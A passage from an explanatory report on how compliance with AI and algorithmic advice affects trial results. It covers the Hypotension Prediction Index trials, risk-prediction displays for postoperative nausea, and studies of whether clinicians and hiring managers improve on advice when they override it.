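A hospital considering a mandate needs to know how many cases would end well if people followed every recommendation, and none of these methods has yet given that figure for the made-up trial. Researchers can set limits on it in the same way as for safety exceptions. People followed the advice in 600 cases, and 540 of those ended well. If they had also followed it in the other 400, anywhere from none to all of those could have ended well. The success rate if everyone complied could therefore be anywhere from 54% to 94%, or from 16 points lower to 24 points higher than with no advisor.

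These limits make no assumption about why people departed from the advice. Narrower answers do, as the table shows.

| Assumption about the 400 unfollowed cases | Would end well if followed | Success under universal compliance |
|---|---|---|
| All would end badly | 0 | 54% |
| Following would make no difference on average | 200 | 74% |
| Following would add 20 points, as in the changed cases | 280 | 82% |
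| They would go as well as the followed cases | 360 | 90% |
| All would end well | 400 | 94% |

A mandate does better than free choice if more than 200 of these 400 cases would have ended well had people followed the advice, and better than having no advisor if more than 160 would have. The effect of following the advice in these cases could be much smaller than 20 points, or even negative, because people saw the advice and still rejected it, perhaps for good reasons. So although the 20 points came from a randomised comparison, they don't justify settling on 82%.

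If researchers have recorded why doctors did or didn't follow the advice, they can adjust for those reasons. Suppose 600 of the patients in the advised arm were stable and 400 were unstable. Doctors followed the advice for 500 of the stable patients, of whom 490 did well (98%), and for 100 of the unstable ones, of whom 50 did well (50%). The adjustment weights the patients whose doctors followed the advice so that they also represent similar patients whose doctors didn't. Each stable patient in the followed group counts as 600 ÷ 500 = 1.2 patients, and each unstable one as 400 ÷ 100 = 4. The estimate for a mandate is therefore 490 × 1.2 + 50 × 4 = 788 good outcomes, compared with 740 under free choice, so a mandate appears to be better.

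That conclusion depends on the assumption that the 300 unstable patients whose doctors rejected the advice were like those whose doctors followed it. The doctors may have rejected it because of something they saw at the bedside. If only 30% of those 300 would have done well with the advice, the total falls to 588 + 50 + 90 = 728, and free choice is better. The data can't rule this out, so researchers should report how different the 300 would have to be to reverse the result. Here, free choice is better if fewer than 34% of them would have done well with the advice.

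Before their experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues applied a related adjustment to the hospital records of 6,928 patients whose doctors had never seen the AI's advice. They gave more weight to patients whose treatment happened to match what the AI would have recommended. By this measure, following the AI was better overall than the doctors' own decisions, but its advantage was significantly smaller in patients whose plausible treatments varied widely, and the doctors may have done better there. An overall estimate is therefore a poor guide to the effect of advice that people reject, since they may reject it mostly in difficult cases like these.

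The method also loses information quickly when patients need many decisions. If doctors and the AI agreed 60% of the time, independently in each four-hour period, only 0.6% of patients would receive ten matching treatments in a row. The estimate would then depend heavily on a few patients, who may be unusual.

Experts can narrow the range without an adjustment by judging the 400 rejected recommendations, although their judgement is a weaker guide than a real outcome. In some trials the structure of the data also narrows it. Ben-Michael and colleagues, for example, put limits on the PSA's performance although no arm had tested it alone. Otherwise the width of the range equals the share of advice that people didn't follow, which is 40 percentage points here and would be 10 if training and encouragement raised compliance to 90%. We can therefore learn a good deal about a mandate from a discretionary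 trial when people follow nearly all the advice, but a mandate would then change few decisions.

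## What happened when the same tool was tested with strong and weak compliance

Blood pressure often drops during surgery, and patients with deeper or longer drops are more likely to have kidney or heart damage afterwards. Anaesthetists usually treat a drop once they see it. The Hypotension Prediction Index, made by Edwards Lifesciences, is supposed to give them a few minutes' warning. It analyses the pressure wave in an artery and produces a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of hypotension, which most of its trials define as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for at least a minute.

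Two randomised trials of the index were published in 2020. Researchers in Amsterdam pressed anaesthetists to act on the warnings, and patients had much less hypotension. In a trial led from Cleveland, clinicians could reject the advice, and patients had as much hypotension with the index as without it. The *PeriOperative Quality Initiative (POQI) international consensus statement on perioperative arterial pressure management* calls these results contradictory. Compliance is a natural explanation. *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues, 2025) states that the index has generally reduced hypotension in trials as long as clinicians acted on enough of the alarms. But the two trials also differed in other ways, some of which may matter more.

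### The Amsterdam and Cleveland trials

Both trials measured hypotension as a time-weighted average. Researchers multiply how far blood pressure falls below 65 mmHg by the number of minutes it stays there, then divide by the length of the operation in minutes. A pressure of 50 mmHg for five minutes of a two-hour operation gives 15 × 5 ÷ 120 = 0.625 mmHg.

*The use of a machine-learning algorithm that predicts hypotension during surgery* (Wijnberge, Schenk and colleagues, 2019) describes the plan for the Amsterdam trial, known as HYPE. A researcher stayed in the theatre throughout each operation. In the intervention group, the monitor sounded an alarm and flashed a light, and the researchers asked the anaesthetist to respond, preferably within two minutes, using a flowchart that led from the likely cause of the coming drop in blood pressure to a treatment. They planned to count departures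 from the protocol. In the control group, they connected the same monitor but covered its screen, and anaesthetists worked as usual. The researchers supervised the protocol closely but did not order anaesthetists to follow it.

Of the 68 patients in HYPE, 60 completed the trial. *Effect of a Machine Learning-Derived Early Warning System for Intraoperative Hypotension* (2020) reports a median of 0.10 mmHg of hypotension in the index group and 0.44 mmHg in the control group (p = 0.001). The median time in hypotension was 8.0 minutes with the index and 32.7 minutes without it. The abstract gives no compliance rate, so the evidence for high compliance in HYPE is the supervision that Wijnberge and colleagues describe.

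The protocol for the Cleveland trial, *Hypotension Prediction Index software for management of hypotension*, calls it a pragmatic trial at two centres. The index ran for every patient, but only clinicians in the guided group could see it. *Hypotension Prediction Index for Prevention of Hypotension during Moderate- to High-Risk Noncardiac Surgery* (Maheshwari and colleagues, 2020) reports that, among 214 patients, the median time-weighted average of mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg was 0.14 mmHg in both groups, and that clinicians took no action after 55% of the alerts.

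### What else differed

The Cleveland patients had little hypotension to prevent. Over a four-hour operation, the typical patient's 0.14 mmHg is equivalent to about seven minutes at a pressure of 60 mmHg, while the 0.44 mmHg in HYPE's control group is equivalent to about 21 minutes. Wijnberge and colleagues designed HYPE to detect a difference of 0.38 mmHg, which they considered clinically relevant. Even if the index had eliminated hypotension in Cleveland, it would have reduced the typical patient's figure by only 0.14 mmHg.

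Low compliance should also have shrunk the effect without removing it. Patients in HYPE had about 77% less hypotension with the index. If the Cleveland clinicians had acted on a random 45% of alerts, and each response had worked as well as in HYPE, hypotension would have fallen by roughly 0.45 × 77 = 35%, from 0.14 to 0.09 mmHg. This is approximate because medians don't shrink in exact proportion. The trial may have missed a difference of that size by chance. Otherwise, the responses worked less well in Cleveland, or clinicians mostly acted on the alerts where acting mattered least.

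The alerts also differed. HYPE used a newer monitor, and its researchers counted an alarm only if the score stayed at 85 or above for at least a minute. In Cleveland, clinicians received an alert when the score passed 85, and Maheshwari and colleagues suspected that some of these alerts came too late to be useful.

The number of false alarms depends heavily on how long the score must stay high before it counts as an alert. Rellum and colleagues calculated the index for 91 patients in Amsterdam whose clinicians never saw it. When they counted an alert as soon as the score reached 85, only 31% of alerts were directly followed by hypotension, compared with 56% when the score had to stay that high for 40 seconds. These percentages may be somewhat too low, because the researchers had no record of treatments and inferred them from sudden rises in pressure. Still, clinicians who ignore half of such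 alerts may often be right.

The treatment protocols also differed. HYPE's flowchart was meant to make the anaesthetist find a cause and treat it promptly. The Cleveland protocol suggested fluid, a drug to narrow the blood vessels, a drug to strengthen the heartbeat, or observation. A clinician who took no action was therefore sometimes following the advice, and the 55% figure probably overstates how often clinicians rejected it. Maheshwari and colleagues thought their protocol might have been too complicated to use quickly.

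A third study suggests that close supervision may not be essential. In *AcumenTM hypotension prediction index guidance for prevention and treatment of hypotension*, Bao, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave the index to clinicians at 11 American hospitals, coached them in its use and left them free to ignore its alerts. Their 406 patients spent an average of 9 minutes in hypotension, compared with 25 minutes for patients at the same hospitals in 2017. But the study was not randomized. When Bao and colleagues used a better comparison group of patients treated during the same period, weighted to resemble those in the trial, the reduction fell from 65% to 35%. Some of that 35% may have come from clinicians paying more attention to blood pressure because they were in a study about it.

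### Removing the alerts that led to no action

Maheshwari and colleagues also did a post hoc analysis, one they had not planned before seeing the data. After they excluded periods when clinicians had not responded to alerts, patients in the guided group had 57% less hypotension. This is a biased estimate of what the index would achieve if clinicians always acted on it, because the analysis selected cases by whether clinicians followed the advice.

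Here the bias could be large enough to produce the whole result. Suppose each group had 100 alerts, hidden from clinicians in the control group, and the same amount of hypotension followed every alert whatever clinicians did. If researchers removed the hypotension that followed the 55 unanswered alerts in the guided group, but none from the control group, they would find 55% less hypotension in the guided group even though the alerts had prevented none.

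Keeping only treated periods in both groups would not solve the problem, because the index would look effective even if treating early did nothing. Without the index, anaesthetists tend to treat patients whose pressure has already fallen, so nearly all the treated periods in the control group would contain hypotension. In the guided group, many of the treated periods would follow false alarms, when pressure would have stayed normal without treatment.

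The answered alerts also don't show what would happen if clinicians acted on the unanswered ones. If an alarm was false, there was no hypotension for treatment to prevent, but treatment could still have pushed the patient's blood pressure too high. *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm* (Tsoumpa, Kyttari and colleagues, 2021), a trial in Athens, found less hypotension but more high blood pressure when anaesthetists used the index with a treatment protocol. If pressure was falling too fast for the drugs to work in time, acting on the alert would have helped less than it did in the answered cases.

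### Was it the index or the treatment protocol?

Even a trial with perfect compliance might not show what the index contributes. Anaesthetists in HYPE's index group had the score, a screen of extra measurements such as the volume of blood the heart was pumping, a flowchart, and a request to act within two minutes, while those in the control group had none of these. Researchers who enforce such a package more strictly can be more certain that patients received it, but they still can't tell which part of it worked.

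A trial in Giessen, Germany, partly separated the effect of the index from that of the treatment protocol. In *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy*, Akbari, Koch and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 75 patients having major head and neck surgery to usual care, a treatment protocol without the index, or a similar protocol with it. The table compares their results with those of the two earlier trials.

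| Median hypotension (mmHg) | Usual care | Protocol alone | Protocol and index |
|---|---|---|---|
| HYPE | 0.44 | – | 0.10 |
| Cleveland | 0.14 | – | 0.14 |
| Giessen | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

In Giessen, the median was 0.32 mmHg lower with the index than with usual care, and the protocol alone achieved 0.31 mmHg of that reduction. The protocol cut the median duration from 46.0 minutes to 9.7, and adding the index reduced it to 7.0.

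Akbari and colleagues conclude instead that only the approach with the index significantly reduced hypotension, because the difference from usual care had a p-value of 0.01 with the index and 0.06 without it. But these two values don't show that the index added anything to the protocol. Showing that requires a direct comparison of the two protocol groups. Akbari and colleagues don't report one, and it would be unlikely to show a significant difference with medians as close as 0.08 and 0.07.

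With about 25 patients in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from the index, and there are some signs of one. A quarter of patients in the protocol-only group had more than 30.7 minutes of hypotension, while a quarter of those in the index group had more than 15.3 minutes. Severe disease before surgery was also more common in the index group (76%) than in the protocol-only group (48%), which may have hidden some of the benefit.

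The index may also have reduced how much treatment patients needed. In the protocol-only group, anaesthetists worked continuously to keep the heart's output at a target. In the index group, they followed the protocol's steps only when the score reached 80. Patients in the index group received a median of 47 mg of dobutamine, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat, compared with 79 mg in the protocol-only group. Akbari and colleagues say this difference was not statistically significant, but sparing patients unnecessary drugs is a plausible use for a prediction.

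Compliance can't account for much of this. Anaesthetists responded correctly at fairly similar rates in the two groups, 64.4% of the time in the protocol-only group and 70.6% in the index group. Both groups had far less hypotension than the usual-care group, even though anaesthetists departed from the protocol about a third of the time.

Another way to isolate the index's effect is to compare it with an ordinary blood-pressure alarm that sounds at 72 mmHg to warn of a fall below 65. Rellum and colleagues found that such an alarm gave about as much warning as the index's 40-second alerts, between two and three minutes on average. It produced many more false alarms, since hypotension followed only 27% of its alerts, compared with 56% for the index. But when they required the pressure to stay below 72 for 40 seconds, the share rose to 50%, and the alarm missed no more episodes than the index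 did. Most of the index's advantage therefore came from waiting 40 seconds, which any monitor could do.

That comparison was made on recordings, and nobody used the alternative alarm to treat patients. *Haemodynamics during surgery* (Florax, 2024), a University of Twente thesis, describes a randomised trial that compared the two in practice. The thesis concludes that a blood-pressure alarm with a raised threshold could effectively replace the index. Its abstract gives no figures, so it is hard to say how close the results were.

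These findings make several of the successful trials hard to interpret. In *Hypotension prediction index for prevention of intraoperative hypotension*, for example, anaesthetists in one group began treatment when the index passed 85, while those in the other began only when pressure fell below 65. The median amount of hypotension was 0.02 mmHg with the index and 0.37 without it. Any rule that made anaesthetists treat earlier might have produced much of that difference.

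HYPE's result therefore probably came mostly from prompt treatment under a clear protocol, and the index itself may have contributed little. A fair test would give both groups the same protocol and supervision and vary only the source of the warning. One group would use the index, and the other would use a plain alarm at about 72 mmHg with the same 40-second delay.

### Whether patients had better outcomes

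Most trials find less hypotension with the index. The meta-analysis *Effectiveness of the hypotension prediction index in non-cardiac surgeries* reports an average reduction of 0.23 mmHg (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.35), although results vary between trials far more than chance would explain. Patients benefit from this reduction only if hypotension causes the damage that tends to follow it, and hypotension may partly be a sign that a patient was already frail.

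The largest trial of the index found no clear benefit. *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025) studied 917 patients at 28 hospitals, 27 of them in Spain. Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 6.1% of the index group and 7.0% of the standard-care group (risk ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.49). Overall, complications were slightly more common with the index (31.9% compared with 29.7%), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

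We can't tell from this trial which step between warning and outcome failed, if any did. No researcher watched the operations, and the trial did not measure how closely anaesthetists followed the protocol or how much hypotension patients had. Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues relied on earlier research to show that the index reduces hypotension. The index did change treatment, since 89.1% of patients in the index group received drugs to raise their blood pressure or support the heart, compared with 76.9% in the standard-care group. But the hospitals already had experience with the index, and nearly half of the standard-care patients had some other form of advanced monitoring, so there may have been little hypotension left to prevent.

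The trial was also too small to detect anything but a large effect. Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues designed it to detect a fall in kidney injury from 10% to 5%. If the true rates are the observed 7.0% and 6.1%, a trial would need about 12,000 patients in each group to detect the difference.

Smaller studies that did measure blood pressure suggest that better compliance might not have changed the result. *Year in Review 2025* (Yao, Asseff and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Habicher and colleagues with 150 patients having lung surgery. Those whose anaesthetists used the index had fewer and shorter episodes of hypotension, but 5 of 75 developed kidney injury, compared with 3 of 71 in the control group. In Giessen, 44% of patients in the index group had complications, compared with 56% in the protocol-only group and 46% in the usual-care group. None of these trials found a clear sign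 of a worthwhile benefit, though they could not rule one out.

More direct evidence comes from a trial that didn't use the index. In *Proactive vs Reactive Treatment of Hypotension During Surgery* (2025), anaesthetists either aimed for blood-pressure goals based on each patient's risk of hypotension or managed pressure in the standard way. Six months later, the average score on a disability questionnaire was 17.7 with the proactive approach and 18.2 with the standard one (95% credible interval for the difference from −1.9 to 0.9). None of the 23 secondary outcomes differed significantly. If preventing hypotension does little for most patients, even a perfect warning system with perfect compliance won't help them much.

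Patients may still benefit where low pressure itself makes them feel ill. In *The Effect of Using Hypotension Prediction Index to Reduce Intraoperative Hypotension*, a trial of 96 women having planned caesareans, the index group had less hypotension (a median of 0.24 mmHg compared with 1.67) and significantly less nausea and vomiting. However, the index came with a finger cuff that measured pressure continuously, while the control group had only ordinary non-invasive monitoring, so the better monitoring could have helped even without a prediction.

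### Adding a recommendation to a prediction

The index shows an anaesthetist that blood pressure is likely to fall, but not what to do about it. Anaesthetists can't comply with a prediction alone, so the HYPE researchers had to give them a flowchart to follow. Kappen and colleagues call a tool *assistive* if it only shows a prediction and *directive* if it also recommends a decision. To run a mandated-compliance trial of an assistive tool, researchers must first make it directive, so the trial tests the recommendation as well as the prediction.

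Kappen and colleagues tested both formats with the same model, which predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The Utrecht trial described at the start used the assistive version. Doctors who saw each patient's risk gave more preventive drugs, but their patients had no less nausea. The model was only moderately accurate. Given one patient who will have nausea and one who won't, it assigns the first a higher risk about 68% of the time.

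In interviews and a survey, the anaesthetists said a percentage was hard to use because they usually made this decision by intuition, and turning a risk into a number of drugs took effort when they had more urgent concerns. They also had to weigh the prediction against factors that were not in the model, such as whether a particular drug might disturb a patient's heart rhythm.

Kappen and colleagues then added a recommendation to the display, based largely on international guidelines, and compared patients treated before and after the change. This time doctors gave more preventive drugs and patients had less nausea. The recommendation seems to have achieved more than the prediction alone, even though doctors could still decide for themselves.

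One possible reason is that a recommendation directs extra drugs to the patients who need them most. Suppose one more drug reduces any patient's risk of nausea by a quarter. Giving it to 100 patients with a 60% risk would prevent 15 cases, while giving it to 100 patients with a 20% risk would prevent only 5. Two groups of doctors could therefore increase their prescribing by the same amount and prevent very different numbers of cases.

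The evidence for the directive version is weaker, though, because the second study was not randomised. Anything else that changed between the two periods, such as the mix of operations or the hospital's practices, could have affected nausea. One known change is that 34 of the 42 senior doctors in the second study had taken part in the first and received its results. They may have prescribed more because they had learned their patients were still being sick.

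Kappen and colleagues think the recommendation was the likely cause, because the changes in prescribing and in nausea both varied with the patient's predicted risk, and a general drift in hospital practice would be less likely to produce that pattern. But doctors who had just spent two years in a trial about predicted risk might have started paying more attention to high-risk patients anyway. The comparison between formats is also indirect, because one was tested in a randomised trial and the other by comparing results before and after it was introduced. To test the formats properly, researchers would randomly assign doctors to see the risk alone or the risk with a recommendation, during the same months.

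Kappen and colleagues could not tell whether the assistive version failed because the model was too inaccurate, because doctors changed their prescribing too little, or because the drugs worked less well than expected. They had tested all three as a "package deal". Nausea later fell when the same model was used with the same kinds of drugs. If that second result is sound, it is more likely that the assistive version failed because of how doctors used the prediction.

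The second study still doesn't show that the hospital needed the model. A simple rule, such as giving every patient the same two preventive drugs, might have reduced nausea as much, just as a plain alarm might replace the blood-pressure index. Researchers could test this by adding a group of doctors who follow the simple rule without seeing any predictions.

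## Whether people improve on the advice when they override it

Overriding the advisor improves accuracy only when correct overrides outnumber mistaken ones. If the advisor is usually right, a person needs some advantage over it. One advantage is having information the advisor lacks. For example, a clinician in Nairobi may know that the pharmacy has run out of the recommended drug. Psychologists call these "broken leg" cases, after Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a man who has just broken his leg will go to the cinema. The other advantage is being able to recognise the advisor's mistakes, as staff in Salt Lake City did when the computer relied on old measurements.

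### One compliance rate, two kinds of error

People can go wrong by rejecting good advice or by accepting bad advice, and a compliance rate doesn't show how often they do either. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) compiles results from seven sets of medical cases. Clinicians answered alone, then saw an AI's advice and gave a final answer. The table uses the paper's counts.

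| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | Clinician with AI | Correct overrides | Mistaken overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 203 | 249 |
| Electrocardiograms | 59% | 70% | 66% | 72 | 102 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 55 | 25 |
| Bowel bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 414 | 702 |
| Bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 339 | 360 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 546 | 360 |
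| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 1,199 | 424 |

The bleeding and colitis tasks came from the same European study. Clinicians' final answers matched the AI's advice 78% of the time on bleeding and 79% on colitis, so compliance rates alone would make the two tasks look alike. But overrides left clinicians 5.6 percentage points less accurate than the AI on bleeding and 4.3 points more accurate on colitis.

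The same problem arises in ordinary practice, where researchers often don't know the right answer. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs on more than 100,000 scans. At first they rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year only 12%. They may have learned to trust a good tool or stopped checking it. Some radiologists rejected half of the flags, while others accepted nearly all of them. If their scans were similar, at least one of these groups must have made many mistakes, but the rejection rates don't show which.

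*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies, recommends "appropriate trust", which means relying on AI only when its advice deserves it. This is a sensible aim, but people who handle both good and bad advice correctly more often than not can still do worse than if they had always complied. In the earlier example, the person and the advisor disagreed in 300 cases, and the advisor was right in 220 of them. Somebody who accepted 60% of the good advice and rejected 90% of the bad would make 72 correct overrides and 88 mistaken ones.

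### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Hiring managers meet applicants, so they have information that a written test lacks. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that recruited for a simple service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. The test seems to have been useful, because workers stayed about 25% longer at locations that had introduced it. This mattered to the firms because they spent weeks training people who typically left after about three months.

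Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed for about 6% less time, even after adjustment for location and the mix of applicants.

This comparison alone doesn't show that the exceptions were mistakes. Managers who made many exceptions may also have been worse at choosing among equally rated applicants. The data don't record job offers, so some of these managers may have hired yellow applicants only after green ones turned them down.

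A more direct test compares applicants whom managers passed over and hired in a later month with the lower-rated applicants hired ahead of them. Green applicants stayed about 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired first, though this estimate is imprecise. When managers hired a red applicant first, the yellow applicants they had passed over stayed about 12% longer than the red one, and the green applicants about 14% longer. If managers had mostly made exceptions for good reasons, we would expect the applicants hired first to have stayed longer. However, the passed-over applicants who eventually got jobs may have been better than those who never did, which would make the exceptions look worse than they were.

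Managers might also have chosen people who would leave sooner but work faster. Hoffman and colleagues found no sign of this in data on output per hour, which they had for about a quarter of the workers. Their results suggest that the managers' extra information did not make up for bias or poor judgement. But they didn't randomly assign managers to have discretion, so we can't tell how much a ban on exceptions would have helped. They also warn that some managers may have valuable information, and that managers' judgement may be more valuable in complex jobs. The test was a scored questionnaire, much simpler than current AI.

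### Radiologists who knew the patient's history

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured separately how much extra information helps and how well people combine it with AI predictions. They asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of disease from past patients' chest X-rays. For each X-ray, the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI used only the X-ray. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists who saw both the X-ray and the history.

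Seeing the history brought the radiologists' estimates about 4% closer to the experts' verdicts. Seeing the AI's predictions made no significant difference on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists weren't ignoring the predictions, because their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's when they could see them. The predictions improved their estimates when the AI gave disease a very low probability and worsened them when it gave an intermediate one, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

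Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes in how radiologists used the AI. First, the radiologists gave it too little weight. In the model that fits their answers best, they gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own judgement 0.88, where 1 is the correct weight for each. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction should multiply those odds by eight, to 2 to 1, or a 67% chance. With the model's weights, the radiologist would say 34%.

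The second mistake is treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence when it comes from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a radiologist who sees a suspicious shadow puts the chance at 50%. The AI predicts 30%. Because this is above the 10% base rate, the radiologist takes it as further evidence of disease and becomes more confident. But the AI's 30% already takes the shadow into account. If the AI usually gives a higher figure for shadows like this one when disease is present, the radiologist should become less confident. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that ignoring the overlap would point radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments, and in that group access to the AI made estimates worse.

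Having useful information is therefore not enough if people combine it badly with the advice. Ideally combining the radiologists' judgement with the AI's predictions would have beaten 86% of the radiologists, while the AI alone beat 78%. Since people fell well short of this ideal, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that it would be better to divide the cases. The AI would decide some alone, mainly those where it was confident, and radiologists would decide most of the others without seeing its predictions. For one common finding on chest X-rays, radiologists would take part in only about half of the cases even if missing it were extremely harmful. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the physician Eric Topol also called for AI and radiologists to have clearly separate roles in an editorial described by RSNA (2025), a society of radiologists.

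Such a division amounts to a mandate for some cases and no advisor for the others. It may not suit radiologists who use AI well. In the experiment, 48% of radiologists improved with AI, and Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found larger gains among those who were better at judging their own accuracy. The experiment used CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 that newer systems have surpassed, so the right division of cases would probably be different today.

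### When the advice is wrong

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice that an AI was wrong when patients' outcomes contradicted it. In two experiments, 223 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

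In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. Physicians gave it to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive but only 56% of the others. This gap would mean about five fewer recoveries among the 30 patients with the less favourable label. In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others.

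Following the labels made them look accurate. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, only because more of the first group received the drug. To see that the labels were wrong, a physician had to look only at treated patients, who recovered equally often in both groups. This would be even harder in real practice, where outcomes take longer to appear and patients differ in more ways.

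The physicians also rated the useless drug's effectiveness at 68 out of 100 for "highly sensitive" patients and 47 for the others, when the correct answer was zero. The AI may not have caused most of this error. People tend to overrate a treatment when most patients recover anyway, and there was no comparison group of physicians who saw the patients without labels. Some physicians may also have reported the 70% recovery rate instead of the drug's effect. Neither explanation accounts for the roughly 20-point difference between the two labels, so that difference is better evidence that the AI influenced the physicians.

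The physicians had little reason to doubt the AI at first. They had no medical history to check its labels against, and nobody had told them whether it had passed any tests. Vinas and colleagues therefore advise caution in applying their results to real patient care.

Clinicians with more information about their patients seem to have done better in a study from Imperial College London. In *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing*, Bolton, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 42 clinicians from 23 British hospitals whether the patients in 12 written cases could switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. The clinicians saw the AI's advice for some cases and only the usual information for others. Many decisions were similar with or without the advice, and Bolton and colleagues report that clinicians could recognise and ignore incorrect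 advice. The clinicians looked at the AI's explanations only 9% of the time, so they probably relied mostly on their own reading of the case.

When the advice made a difference, it discouraged switching (odds ratio 0.13, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.50). An odds ratio of 0.13 would reduce an even chance of switching to about one in nine. Hospitals already switch patients too rarely, according to CAMO-Net's *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing* (2025), an account by the research network behind the study, so this influence could be harmful if the advice were too cautious.

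These results fit the idea that people need their own evidence to catch an advisor's mistakes, but the two studies differed in many other ways. The antibiotic study was also so small that, if about half of the clinicians saw the advice for each case, it could reliably detect only differences of roughly 40 percentage points or more in any one case. Clinicians may also have made similar decisions with and without the AI because they ignored good advice as well as bad.

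### Whether overrides lose value as systems improve

When an advisor makes fewer mistakes, people have fewer to correct and more good advice that they might wrongly reject. The table below extends the earlier example of 1,000 cases, in which the person alone is right 710 times. When the discerning person disagrees with the advisor, they reject 60% of the bad advice and 5% of the good advice.

| Advisor's accuracy | Disagreements where the advisor is right | Disagreements where the person is right | Discerning person's correct minus mistaken overrides |
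|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 220 | 80 | +37 |
| 95% | 260 | 20 | −1 |
| 99% | 285 | 5 | −11 |

Overriding helps only if the person is more likely to reject bad advice than good advice by a factor greater than the second column divided by the third. This threshold is 2.75 for the first advisor, 13 for the second and 57 for the third. The discerning person is 12 times as likely to reject bad advice as good advice, which is well above the threshold for the first advisor and just below it for the second. A person who used to improve on the advice by overriding it can therefore start to do worse than the advice if the advisor gets better and their own judgement stays the same.

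The seven tasks that Campagner and colleagues analysed follow this pattern. Overrides did more harm than good in all four tasks where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and more good than harm in the three where the AI was slightly less accurate. This may also help explain why the human-AI combinations in the 2024 review described earlier did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

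In the four tasks where overrides did harm in Campagner and colleagues' data, clinicians lost more by sticking to their wrong answers than by deferring to the AI, perhaps because they had already committed themselves to an answer. Clinicians whose first answer was right kept it 85–91% of the time when the AI disagreed, but they also kept 59–84% of their wrong answers when the AI was right. These results don't seem to fit the paper's suggestion that a strong AI sets a "dominance trap", in which people rely on it too much and stop correcting its errors. On colorectal lesions, clinicians gave up 36% of their right answers when the AI disagreed, yet they benefited overall because they gave up 77% of their wrong ones.

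People may still pay less attention to an advisor that is nearly always right. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua found that recruiters given low-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance. He concludes that people and AI together may sometimes do best with a worse AI. Choosing the worse AI would be justified only if the people using it also outperformed the better AI working alone.

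The strongest reason to expect overrides to keep some value is that better reasoning can't supply a missing fact. Suppose the person has a relevant fact that the advisor lacks in 15 of the 20 disagreements where the 95% accurate advisor is wrong. If the person overrides only in those 15 cases, the total rises from 950 right decisions to 965. But people also have to recognise which facts matter. If they also override good advice 15 times because of irrelevant details, they lose the whole gain. The hiring managers had extra information too, but their exceptions still seem to have done more harm than good.

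Whether overriding the advice helps also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If accepting a piece of bad advice does five times as much harm as rejecting a piece of good advice, the discerning person's three correct overrides would count as 15, against about 14 mistaken ones. Their overrides would then do slightly more good than harm, even with the 99% accurate advisor.

People's advantage in information may also shrink. CheXpert couldn't use the clinical history that helped the radiologists, but a newer system might. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes reports that language models now outperform physicians at gathering information as well as at diagnosis. None of the studies in this section shows how well people override such models. Vinas and colleagues used a fictitious AI, and five of the seven tasks in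 Campagner and colleagues' analysis used simulated advice, so those results are better evidence of how people respond to advice than of what current systems get wrong.

A hospital could test whether its staff's overrides are worth keeping by first having staff record the reason for each one. Some overrides will rest on a fact the advisor didn't have, such as an allergy missing from the record, and others on a different view of the same evidence. Independent experts could then judge a sample of each kind. If only the first kind tends to be right, the hospital could require staff to follow the advice unless they name a relevant fact the advisor lacks. It could also pass those facts to the advisor where possible.

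## Whether uptake in a trial predicts uptake in use

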